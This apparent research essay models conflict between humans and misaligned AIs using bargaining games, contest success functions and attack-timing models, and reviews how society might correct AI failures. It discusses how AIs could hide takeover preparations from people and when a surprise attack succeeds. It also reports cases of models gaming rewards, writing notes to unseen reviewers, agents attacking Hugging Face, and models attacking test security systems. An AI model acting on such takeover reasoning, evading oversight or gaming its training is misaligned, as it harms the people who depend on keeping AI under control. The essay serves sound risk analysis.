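The deal may break down if one side is becoming stronger. Suppose the two sides have to share a pot of 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war gets 80 in each of the years that remain. Humans have a 50% chance of winning 800 if they fight now, so they expect 400. An equal split would give each side 500, so both would prefer it to war today. But suppose AIs improve so much during the first year that humans' chance of winning falls to 10%. From then on, the AIs expect 72 a year from war and won't accept less, which leaves humans at most 28 a year. Even if the AIs gave them the entire pot in the first year, humans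 would get no more than 100 + 9 × 28 = 352 in total. They would do better to attack at once, and AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

Both sides would still prefer the equal split if they could rely on it. They fight because the AIs can't credibly promise not to use their future strength. Goldstein expects this problem to be especially severe with AI, because capabilities grow with data and computing power, can appear suddenly, and may grow even faster once AIs do the research.

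A slower shift in power is less dangerous. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational rivals may be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts continuously. Suppose humans' chance of winning a war falls by four percentage points a year, from 50% in the first year to 14% in the tenth. The AIs could make peace as good for humans as war by giving them about 69% of the pot in the first year, falling gradually to about 11% in the tenth. They could offer slightly more and still do much better than by fighting. So a slow shift makes peace possible, but the bargain doesn't preserve humans' share of power.

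War can also break out because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 100, and war would destroy a fifth of them. If humans are certain of winning, they expect 80 from war. If the AIs think the chances are even, they expect 40. No deal can give both sides what they expect, because the total is 120. The same problem arises whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are unusually likely to disagree because they have never fought each other, tests of AI capability are a poor guide to military strength, and either side may bluff. Some people may also assume that AIs could never be more than docile tools.

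Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully and limiting how fast they grow. Slower growth could turn a sudden shift in power into a gradual one. But he points out that a bargain about whether AIs may improve themselves, or whether people may switch them off, would itself change the balance of power. Compromise is therefore difficult, because each concession weakens the side that makes it.

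His model has two sides, though he says the AI side could be a single AI, a swarm of copies or a union of different systems. It is less clear how the model would apply to AIs that were rivals of each other. Humans might make peace with one AI and still have to fight another. An AI that agreed to limit its own growth could fall behind a competitor that didn't. But rivals might also help enforce a limit, since each would have a reason to expose the others' cheating.

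The model is also of little use for an AI vastly stronger than humanity. Goldstein sets such systems aside because the stronger side would lose very little by fighting, as when a person steps on an anthill. A reader of the post that introduced *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* thinks a disaster caused by AI would be more like an earthquake or an asteroid than a war between rivals. The reader argues that learning to negotiate with humans would be only a small part of what ants needed to do to survive. If AIs quickly become strong enough to lose little by fighting humans, bargaining models apply only to a short period, though perhaps an important one.

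### Could contracts make peace last?

Salib and Goldstein think law could make peace more attractive if it gave AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. AIs are now the property of the companies that build them. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, so a misaligned AI has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

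A right not to be switched off would not reliably prevent an AI from rebelling. Salib and Goldstein show that such a right could make an AI prefer obedience to rebellion in one version of the game. But if the gain from a one-sided attack falls from 5,000 to 3,999, no version of the right can do this. The AI would need at least 1,000 for obeying to be as good as attacking, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because it benefits AIs and leaves humans worse off.

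Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. In the simplest version of the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking at the start. Courts can enforce a contract to exchange a vaccine for computing power, and a long series of such deals gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because a war might leave no court to enforce it.

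The result depends on how long each side expects trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But with constant discounting, even an endless series of trades may not be enough. If each trade has a chance *r* of being the last, the expected total is 3/*r*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, both sides must expect trade to last more than about four and a half years. The numbers are only illustrative, and larger or growing gains would make peace easier. But an AI that expected to stop needing humans within a year or two would have much less reason to wait.

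The danger would be greater if both sides knew exactly when trade would end. Neither would have a reason not to attack on the last day, so each would want to attack the day before, and so on back to the beginning. Salib and Goldstein accept that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end. The end of the Goldilocks zone is therefore dangerous even before it arrives if people and AIs can foresee it.

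Even if long-term trade is worth more than conquest, a side that expects to be attacked does best by attacking, so each side has to believe that the other will choose peace. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs legal rights would help by signalling that humans intended to trade. They look for Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. AIs that can bind themselves in advance might behave differently. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* sketches a model in which AIs can make such commitments, and the model doesn't imply that they would reach a Nash equilibrium.

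AIs might also use their earnings to become strong enough to stop trading and attack. Salib and Goldstein think this risk is smaller than it looks, because those AIs would have attacked anyway if they had no rights. Salib and Goldstein would also make the rights conditional on duties, such as not improving their own capabilities without human oversight. Their argument seems reasonable if the alternative is war. But if people could have kept control of the AIs without a war, granting the AIs property might give up an advantage and gain nothing in return.

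Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, and suggest that this may be realistic when the first AGI appears. In a world with several AIs, one might break its contracts and attack humans while the others still wanted to trade. The others might defend humans to avoid losing them as customers, but each might instead join the attack for fear of getting nothing.

### Can humans share power with misaligned AIs?

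Carlsmith thinks incentives may be able to restrain agents who don't share our goals, but that precautions have to improve as the agents become more capable. In his 2021 report, he imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who only wants money for himself. Carlsmith can pay Bob for his work and keep him away from the company's bank account, and the law gives Bob a reason not to steal. But if Bob were much better at hacking, he might get into the account anyway, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the law might not deter him. Carlsmith allows that other AI systems could help improve the precautions, but he calls trying to control powerful agents with different goals "an extremely dangerous game".

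He has even less hope for a compromise made after misaligned AIs have gained power that people can't take back, since AIs with long-term goals would keep trying to increase their share. They could do this without breaking any agreement, by renegotiating whenever they became stronger, as the AIs do in the ten-year example. Each new agreement could be better than war for both sides while leaving humans with less.

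Such a compromise would be more stable if the AIs' goals were easy to satisfy. Goldstein mentions a theory that a rising power is more likely to start a war if it is dissatisfied with the status quo. An AI that could do everything it wanted with a thousandth of the galaxy would have little to gain by driving people off the Earth, while an AI that always wanted more might eventually do so even for a small gain. With several strong AIs, humans would need either all of them to be content, or the contented ones to be able and willing to restrain the rest.

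## What decides whether a bid for power succeeds?

What humans could get from AIs by bargaining depends on what each side expects from a fight. Carlsmith thinks the success of a bid for power depends on both the AI's absolute capability and the strength of the opposition. A system that could have taken over the world of 2021, when he was writing, might fail in the world where it is actually built, because people there would probably have much better ways to detect and contain dangerous AI. Their defences might include AI tools with no long-term goals and AI agents that they had managed to align, at least for certain jobs. Rival misaligned systems might also get in the way.

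Carlsmith adds that an AI can be "better than human" and still be far from "arbitrarily capable". An AI that outperforms the best individual engineer may still be no match for a large company of engineers with the best available tools, including AI. He accepts that people cannot foresee every strategy a very capable system might find, but he doesn't think they should assume it could do anything physically possible.

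### Supercapabilities and superpowers

In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler makes a related distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers, the latter a term he takes from Bostrom. A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards. A superpower is an ability, in an area such as hacking or developing technology, that substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time.

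For example, an AI that could break into almost any computer in use in 2021 would have had a superpower that year. If every large company used an equally good AI to repair its software, the same AI would have only a supercapability. Drexler expects superintelligent systems to have supercapabilities, but whether one has a superpower depends on what capabilities everyone else has.

He argues that a well-prepared world could survive superintelligent agents that don't share human values. Advanced AI systems would first simulate attacks and defences, under rules that favoured the attacker but gave the defender far more resources. People would then build the defences that worked, with a large margin of safety, and monitor anyone who might be able to do serious physical harm. He notes that some practical operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. Such proofs are valuable, but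 they don't protect an organisation whose staff an AI can bribe or deceive.

This plan requires people to build the defences before the dangerous agents arrive. Drexler thinks that is possible because AI services could become extremely capable without anyone building autonomous agents. But companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and nobody has built defences on the scale he describes. It is also unclear who would run such defences. An organisation that could watch and restrain everyone else might itself be the dominant power, which is the outcome the defences are meant to prevent. Drexler hopes for impartial security services but says they raise questions about law and political order that he can't explore.

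### What would hold an AI back?

Carlsmith lists several ways an AI could gain power, partly to show how much could stop it.

Physical constraints mainly limit computing power, technology and automated infrastructure. An AI with more hardware can run more copies of itself, but a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars. New technology may require laboratories, workers and experiments, and an AI cannot make an experiment finish sooner by thinking faster. An AI that wanted to improve itself might need more computing power than its developers used to train it. Factories and power grids would be most useful to an AI if they could run without human workers, as more of them probably will.

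An AI that can't become much more capable might still become very numerous. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky gives a simplified example in which a company trains the first AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. The computing power used for training would be enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money to rent more hardware. Karnofsky also suggests that a world with few AIs could in many ways be more dangerous than one with a huge number, because a single AI that began copying itself would have little competition for server space. He doubts that a balance of power would protect humans from AIs willing to coordinate, but he seems to accept that AIs unwilling to coordinate would get in each other's way.

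An AI's access to money, human labour and social influence would depend on people's choices. It could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people, but they might refuse or report it. Its earnings would depend on its starting position and its competitors. The first AI to be much better than humans at trading shares might make a fortune, but ten equally good ones would compete away most of each other's profits.

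Whether hacking and secrecy succeed depends on how good other people's defences are at the time. Anything that requires a factory or a large laboratory would also be hard to hide. The main limit on coordination is a lack of trust, which is likely to be a bigger obstacle for rival systems than for copies of one system.

An AI might also be unwilling to use some of these methods. Carlsmith points out that developers might remove a system's willingness to harm humans directly but fail to stop it from seeking power in other ways.

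### A simple model of strength

Economists use contest success functions to describe how the resources each side commits to a war, a lawsuit or an election affect its chance of winning. A common version is:

*p* = *A*<sup>*m*</sup> / (*A*<sup>*m*</sup> + *H*<sup>*m*</sup>)

Here *p* is the attacker's chance of winning, *A* is its strength and *H* is the strength of the opposition. The exponent *m*, which Hirshleifer (1989) calls the "mass effect parameter" in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, determines how much an advantage in strength affects the chance of winning. An attacker twice as strong as the opposition wins 67% of the time when *m* is 1, 80% when *m* is 2, and 97% when *m* is 5.

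Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, call this formula the workhorse of the economics of conflict and explain that the exponent can be seen as a measure of how noisy the contest is. Strength hardly matters when the exponent is close to zero, but the stronger side almost always wins when it is very large.

The function can show when humans benefit from divisions among AIs. Suppose there are ten misaligned AIs with a strength of 1 each, and human opposition has a strength of 10. If the AIs act together, the two sides are equally strong, so the AIs have a 50% chance of winning, whatever *m* is.

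If ten AIs make separate, independent attempts, each has a 1/11, or 9%, chance of winning when *m* is 1. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (10/11)<sup>10</sup>, or about 61%. When *m* is 2, each has a 1/101 chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9%.

Finally, suppose four of the AIs side with humans and the other six act together. The contest is then 6 against 14.

| What the ten AIs do | Chance humans lose if *m* = 1 | Chance humans lose if *m* = 2 |
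|---|---|---|
| All act together | 50% | 50% |
| Each makes a separate attempt | 61% | 9% |
| Six act together and four help humans | 30% | 16% |

Humans do better in both cases if some of the AIs join them. If the AIs merely fail to cooperate with each other, humans may end up much better off or worse off. Ten weak attackers are much less dangerous than one strong one when strength matters a great deal, but when luck matters more, they have ten chances to be lucky. In this example, separate attempts are safer for humans than a joint one only if *m* is above about 1.14.

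The table also assumes that each separate attempt faces opposition at full strength, which may be unrealistic. If humans instead lose one unit of strength each time they defeat an AI, the tenth AI faces an opposition of only 1, and the chance that at least one AI wins rises to 91% when *m* is 1 and 70% when *m* is 2. But humans might strengthen their defences after each attempt. If they gain one unit each time, the chance is 50% when *m* is 1 and 5% when *m* is 2.

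The attempts may not be independent either. If they all depend on whether human defences have one particular hidden flaw, then either the first attempt succeeds or all ten fail. The risk to humans would then be 9% when *m* is 1 and 1% when *m* is 2, instead of 61% and 9%.

The AIs might also fight humans and each other at the same time. Extending the function to this case, each side's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power *m*, divided by the sum of all sides' strengths, each raised to the same power. When *m* is 1, humans have a 50% chance of winning the eleven-way fight, the same as if the AIs were united against them. When *m* is 2, humans have a 91% chance.

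### What the model leaves out

Defenders often have an advantage over equally strong attackers. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version of the function that accounts for this by weighting the two sides differently. If human strength counts double and *m* is 1, the ten AIs have a 33% chance of succeeding together, and a 39% chance that at least one succeeds if they act separately. Both figures are lower than before, but separate attempts are still more dangerous. Other versions allow a stalemate. A long one would leave humans with some power, though perhaps in a badly damaged world.

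The function also assumes that only the ratio of the two sides' strengths matters. Hirshleifer suggests that sometimes the difference matters instead, as in this alternative:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*k*(*H* − *A*)</sup>)

Here *k* determines how much a given gap matters. We can choose *k* so that a single AI with a strength of 1 again has a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, against an opposition with a strength of 10. If both sides then double in strength, perhaps because new technology helps them in the same proportion, the AI's chance stays at 9% if the ratio matters but falls to about 1% if the difference matters, because the gap has grown from 9 to 18. So if the difference matters, AI development that strengthened everyone in proportion could make the stronger side safer.

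Hirshleifer thinks the ratio model fits a battle on uniform ground, where both sides have full information and their weapons stay effective. The difference model fits better if there are places to hide, if information is poor, or if the winner gets tired and distracted. Under the difference model, even a side that commits nothing to the contest keeps some chance of success, or some share of the prize, because finding and taking everything requires effort from the winner. This might be mildly encouraging for humans, who could scatter and hide, but AIs would probably not tire and might be very good at searching.

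It is hard to know which values to use even for ordinary wars. Jia and Skaperdas report that few people have tried to estimate these functions from data. They describe Rotte and Schmidt's study of battles since 1600, which found that having more soldiers still mattered, while better leadership raised the attacker's predicted chance of success by about 45 percentage points. An advantage in technology had no clear effect. Historians rated the armies' leadership and morale already knowing the results, so hindsight may have biased the ratings, although Jia and Skaperdas mention evidence that this bias was not severe.

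Technology could still matter in a war between humans and AIs. Armies that fight each other usually have fairly similar weapons. Battles between armies whose technology differs by a few years are poor evidence about a war against AIs that can design new weapons much faster than humans can, and nobody has data on wars of that kind.

### Attacking before the other side is ready

A weaker AI might still win if it struck before its opponent had prepared any defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this situation to predict whether one AGI will disable its rivals. The simplest version has two AGIs, a leader and a rival that starts its take-off later, after a delay called the lag. Each AGI's take-off ends when it is acting autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence. The leader then prepares to attack and the rival prepares to defend itself. The attack permanently disables the rival if it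 comes before the defence is ready, and fails otherwise.

Both take-offs last equally long in the model, so their length cancels out. The leader wins if:

attack time < lag + defence time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 units of time to prepare, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader wins because its attack is ready after 100 units, and the rival's defence is not ready until 101. If both AGIs have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the defence takes 75. The lag is still 51, so the defence is ready after 126 units and the rival survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that limiting AGIs' resources could make a multipolar outcome more likely.

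In other words, the leader wins if its lead is greater than the difference between attack time and defence time. In the first example, attacking takes 50 longer than defending, so a lead of 51 is just enough. In the second, it takes 75 longer, so the same lead is too short. The necessary lead shrinks as AIs get faster, even if attack and defence speed up by the same factor. If AGIs became so capable that both took a tenth as long as in the first example, a lead of 6 would be enough.

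If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins however small its lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defence may often take longer in conflicts over computer security, at least when neither side has invested much. Suppose a program has a hundred flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one at random. The chance that they find the same flaw is only 1%, so the attacker will almost certainly have a way in. If both have time to find all hundred, the defender can repair everything. So more investment may eventually favour defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that human engineers could give AGIs a head start by finding and repairing flaws before take-off ends, perhaps with automated tools.

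### How confident should we be that the leader would win?

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack or the defence would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to use the model with probabilities. They first imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. This person might be 92% confident that either the lag or the defence will last longer than the attack. The leader wins in all of those cases, so the person's probability of a unipolar outcome should be at least 92%. In the remaining 8% of cases, the attack takes longer than either, and the result depends on whether it takes longer than both combined.

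They also give two examples in which the lag, attack time and defence time follow normal distributions with standard deviations of at most 3. When the averages are 60, 6 and 3 respectively, the leader is almost certain to win. When they are 15, 30 and 3, the leader has only about a 0.3% chance.

These results are extreme partly because the distributions are narrow. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time in the second example were 15 instead of 3, the leader's chance would rise from 0.3% to about 29%. The wider distributions seem more reasonable, since we know very little about how long an AGI would take to prepare an attack. The model may be more useful for showing which changes would help than for making confident predictions.

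An AGI that could win might also choose not to attack. In a later version of the model, each AGI compares the expected values of attacking its rival and leaving it alone. Suppose it values victory at 100, a failed attack at 0 and peace at 60. It should attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace, it should attack however small its chance. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because it may be about to lose. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour making AGIs less certain of their position and of their rivals' capabilities.

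More rivals also make a complete victory harder, since the leader has to strike each before its defence is ready. If the leader had an independent 90% chance of disabling each of nine rivals, it would have a 39% chance of disabling them all. But these chances would probably not be independent. The other rivals start later than the closest one, so a leader that can disable the closest in time may find the rest easier. Extra rivals would then help prevent a complete victory mainly because the leader has to divide its resources, or because the rivals have different weaknesses.

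### When humans are the defenders

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the timing model fits an attack on humanity. Humans don't go through take-off, so the lag has no natural meaning for them. In addition, an AGI might disable a rival AI with one successful cyberattack, whereas disempowering humanity would probably be more like a conventional war. They recommend using contest functions to model an attack on humanity.

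The inequality can still be useful if we define the lag as the time between an AI starting to prepare and people noticing. Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, and people need 50 days to respond once they know about it. The AI succeeds if it stays hidden for more than 50 days. Noticing a day earlier helps people as much as responding a day faster. If they had already built their defences, as Drexler proposes, the response time might be close to zero, and the AI would have to hide its preparations almost until the end.

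With several AIs, rivals might spot preparations for a bid for power sooner than people would, and might help build defences faster. They could also help hide the preparations if they expected to share the gains.

If several AIs are preparing separate attacks, the outcome depends heavily on how people react to finding one of them. With ten AIs and an independent 20% chance of noticing each in time, people have an 89% chance of noticing at least one. If that leads them to check the other nine thoroughly, having many attackers makes a surprise less likely. If they stop only the ones they notice, they have about a one in ten million chance of stopping all ten.

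Timing matters less if humans can still win after losing the first battle. They live all over the world and don't depend on a single computer system, so many of them might still be able to fight even after a complete surprise. The outcome would then depend on the two sides' strength, as in the contest function. But an AI that seized chip factories and power stations in its surprise attack would begin the longer war with a large advantage.

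### Fast, discontinuous and concentrated take-off

Both models suggest that the gap between the leader and everyone else matters, and the size of that gap depends partly on how AI capabilities grow. Carlsmith distinguishes several kinds of take-off that people often run together:

- In a fast take-off, AI becomes much more capable and riskier in a short time.
- In a discontinuous take-off, it does so much faster than past trends would have led people to expect.
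- In a concentrated take-off, one actor or group ends up with much more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else. The actor may be a misaligned AI.

A take-off can be fast, discontinuous or concentrated without being either of the others. If AI had been improving very quickly for years, a fast take-off might continue the trend, and several companies might go through it together. A take-off could also be concentrated but slow, for example if one company spent twenty years buying its competitors. Carlsmith separates all three from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce explosive growth in capabilities. That growth might not happen, because research by AI systems could run into diminishing returns.

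Only a concentrated take-off directly favours a unipolar outcome. However, as Bostrom argued, a fast take-off can turn even a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose two developers' AIs improve at the same rate, one is three months ahead, and an AI's strength in a contest is proportional to its capability. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 19% stronger than its rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as strong. When *m* is 1, the leader's chance of winning is 54% in the first case and 89% in the second. When *m* is 2, its chances are 59% and 98%.

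A fast take-off could also shorten the time needed for attack and defence without shortening the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that the length of take-off does not directly affect who wins, provided the lag, attack time and defence time stay the same. But they accept that AGIs which are very advanced by the end of take-off will need less time to attack and defend.

Recent progress has accelerated without giving any one model a lasting lead. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The index combines the results of many tests, so a quirk in one of them is unlikely to explain the change. The acceleration is still much smaller than what people usually mean by discontinuous take-off. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year,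 but that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

This is some evidence that faster progress need not be concentrated, but it comes from a period when humans still directed AI research. Drexler thinks automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. If progress accelerates steeply and depends on tools that each company keeps to itself, the leader may use its better tools to build still better ones and widen its lead.

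### How far apart are AI developers?

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026, the open models had been an average of four months behind, with a gap of 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than when Epoch AI last measured it in October 2025.

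Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In March 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) found that the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A 25-point lead means that people should prefer the higher-rated model only about 54% of the time.

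These figures make it seem unlikely that one developer is already far ahead of all the others. But they are only a rough proxy for the lag in the timing model or the difference in strength in the contest function.

Lags between AI models are hard to measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models every few weeks or months, so a trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. Suppose the leader scored 145 in January and 150 in May, and a competitor scores 148 in August. The competitor is seven months behind if we compare it with the January model and three months behind if we use the May model. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each group's scores and compare the lines.

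The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months, rather than four, on a test of whether models could understand photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The lag could be different again in hacking or military planning, which would matter more in a bid for power.

Tests of models are also weak evidence of who could use them to gain power. If two developers have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips is stronger because it can run ten times as many copies. The comparisons also cover only models that people outside the companies can test, and a developer might have a much better model that it has not released.

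Some followers may also be close behind because the leaders sell access to their models and publish research. A follower can train its own model on the answers of a more capable one, a technique called distillation, and can learn from the published research. If the leading company stopped selling access to its best model and used it only for its own research, competitors would lose some of this help and could fall further behind at the time when the gap mattered most.

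Even an accurate figure for the lag would not settle who would win, because the outcome also depends on how long an attack and a defence take to prepare. If the leader were four months ahead, its rival would start preparing about 120 days later. A defence that took 100 days would then be ready 220 days after the leader started. An attack that took 200 days to prepare would come 20 days before the defence was ready, and the leader would overpower its rival. If the attack took 300 days, the rival would be ready 80 days before it came. Nobody has good estimates of either preparation time for AI systems that could seriously attempt to take over.

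## Can society correct failures before humans lose power?

If people can stop dangerous AI systems before a contest between humans and AIs starts, it matters less who would win one. Carlsmith uses "correction" for cases where people notice an AI system seeking power in ways they did not intend and stop it before it succeeds. This would be easy if a company saw its model trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and could shut it down, but much harder if the model had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

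One failure can also change how people treat every later system. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and adopt new safety standards, and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. Carlsmith calls these corrective feedback loops. He thinks they could well be enough to avert catastrophe, but he describes several ways they could fail, some of which depend on how many developers there are.

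### How one failure can prevent the next

The loop begins when an AI system misbehaves. People then have to notice, contain it, and change their practices or laws, and the change has to make later systems less dangerous. If each of these four steps has an independent 80% chance of going well, the whole loop works only about 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>).

Society may get several attempts to correct failures. Over five failures, the correction loop has about a 93% chance of working at least once, provided the attempts are independent and people can recover from all five. So a lot depends on how many small failures come before one that nobody can undo.

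Early, containable failures are known as warning shots. Carlsmith expects some, because weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when people will catch them. Researchers may also provoke misbehaviour in controlled settings. The earlier a warning shot comes, the more time people have to understand it. But some of the most worrying behaviour can't appear very early, because a system must understand the difference between a test and real use before it can behave well in tests while planning to seek power later.

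Most technologies became safe through trial and error, including many plane crashes and rocket explosions. Carlsmith thinks AI leaves less room for error, because a misaligned system might resist people's attempts to correct it, while nuclear contamination is only hard to clean up. He compares a very capable misaligned system to an engineered virus that people could not learn to store safely through trial and error, because a single escape could kill nearly everyone.

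### Nuclear power, cloning and climate change

People have sometimes held back from technologies that looked profitable or useful. Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents contributed to a large drop in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He also mentions human cloning, which people have avoided mainly for ethical reasons.

Nuclear power fits the loop well, since restrictions followed accidents. But Carlsmith thinks cutting back on nuclear power plausibly did more harm than good, so a strong response to a failure isn't always good. Nuclear power was also relatively easy to restrict. A plant takes years to build and is impossible to hide, and an electricity company that gives one up can burn coal instead.

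Human cloning doesn't quite fit the loop of failure and correction, because people rejected it without waiting for a disaster. It shows that societies can refuse a technology, but they gave up little by refusing this one. No country expected a rival's cloning to make it lose a war, and no company expected a competitor's cloning to bankrupt it.

Carlsmith's counterexample is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s. A scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem has kept getting worse. Many countries and companies contribute to it, and each keeps the benefits of its own emissions while sharing the harm with everyone else.

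AI developers have similar incentives, and they would give up far more by stopping than anyone gave up by not cloning people. But as Carlsmith notes, harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it. The developers might also be among the victims. These differences should make AI failures easier to correct than climate change, at least when the failures are visible.

### Corrections that come too late or miss the cause

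Rapid progress leaves less time for every step. Suppose it takes a year to pass a law after a failure. The law will first apply to systems twice as capable as the one that failed if AI capability doubles every year, and sixteen times as capable if it doubles every three months. A company can recall a product much faster than a legislature can pass a law, but a recall does nothing about the next product. Carlsmith adds that rapid progress would disrupt society in other ways at the same time.

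A correction can also remove the symptom and leave the cause. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Suppose a model tells 100 lies a day and its developers detect 80. If training removed only those 80, the developers would see no lies, although the model would still tell 20 a day.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a mild case of this problem at the company. A model in training kept earning a reward for piling on disclaimers, though the reward was meant to encourage honesty. It had also learned to write notes to "the reviewer" when nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic changed the tasks that had taught these habits, threw away three days of training, and resumed from a point before the model had learned them.

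By 4 July 2026, OpenAI's agents had overloaded a server that they were using to exchange messages. OpenAI blocked one of their methods, removed exposed passwords and later rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, a symptom of a wider problem. It then resumed the tests without having recognised that problem. The agents began their attack on Hugging Face about a week after the outage.

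Failures also become harder to correct if capable systems wait to misbehave until people are less able to stop them. Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as systems improve, whether or not the systems are better aligned, because they will get better at predicting what people would catch. People might then conclude that the earlier failures came from stupidity rather than bad objectives. The period of obvious misbehaviour could be very short, since a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand the consequences of being caught. After its release, such a system might behave well until other AIs had disrupted society enough to weaken resistance.

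A fall in bad behaviour is therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which models faced very hard or impossible hacking tasks and had a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and the newer Astra never did. We can't tell from this test alone whether Astra is better aligned, as OpenAI believes, or was better at recognising a trap.

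If competition makes AIs try to take power early, as in titotal's model, a world with many impatient AIs could give people more failed attempts to learn from than a world with one patient AI, though an early attempt might also succeed.

### How the alignment tax handicaps careful developers

Even when people understand a failure, correcting it may take time or money, or make the system less capable, a burden known as the alignment tax. Suppose the capability of a developer's AI doubles with every six months of work, and a careful developer spends a fifth of its time on safety. After two years, a competitor that started level and spent no time on safety will have a system about 74% more capable. If strength in a contest were proportional to capability, and *m*, the exponent in the contest function, were 2, the competitor's system would beat the careful developer's about 75% of the time.

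Carlsmith points out that the tax would also affect defence, by leaving aligned AIs weaker than the misaligned ones they are supposed to stop.

One drawback of stronger safeguards is that they can delay other work. In 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time. Most of this happened before the company knew about that summer's incidents. OpenAI expected that year that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computers against attack.

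Safety can also make a product better. Carlsmith observes that cleaning robots that killed people's cats wouldn't make much money, so developers have a commercial reason to make AI do what customers want. The safety tax is a bigger problem when a system is useful and appears safe but would seek power in circumstances its developers never tested. Customers wouldn't pay much more for a system without that flaw if they couldn't tell the difference.

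A developer without competitors could take extra safety measures and lose only time, but one with competitors could also lose its position. If careful developers refuse to match the risks that others take, the least careful companies may end up with the most powerful systems, although Carlsmith notes that responsible developers may attract more money and talent.

### Why the number of developers matters

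Having more developers can make a dangerous release more likely, even if they are all equally careful. Suppose several developers have each built a system with a 10% chance of disempowering humans. None would knowingly release a system with a risk above 5%, but each has an independent one-in-six chance of wrongly estimating that its system falls below that limit. With one developer, the chance of a release is about 17%. With ten, the chance that at least one underestimates the risk and releases its system is about 84%.

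If every release independently has a 10% chance of disempowering humans, the overall risk is about 1.7% with one developer and 15% with ten. This calculation doesn't depend on whether one AI or many would hold power afterwards. Someone could therefore agree with Carlsmith that humans are equally disempowered in both cases, and still think ten developers are much more dangerous than one.

The number of developers can also differ from the number of dominant AIs. Ten developers might race until one system defeats all the others. A multipolar outcome could arise from a single developer losing control of several models with different goals. Policies that reduce the number of developers therefore don't necessarily make a single dominant AI more likely.

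The example exaggerates the danger if developers rely on the same safety tests, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. But it also leaves out that some developers are less cautious than others, which increases the danger. Carlsmith expects the number of actors able to build dangerous systems to grow unless people prevent it, and some will care more about profit or face weaker laws. No developer can recall an open-weight model after a failure.

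A single developer might be reckless too. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $50 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion and can't lose more than that, its own expected loss is only $5 billion, so it can expect to profit by going ahead.

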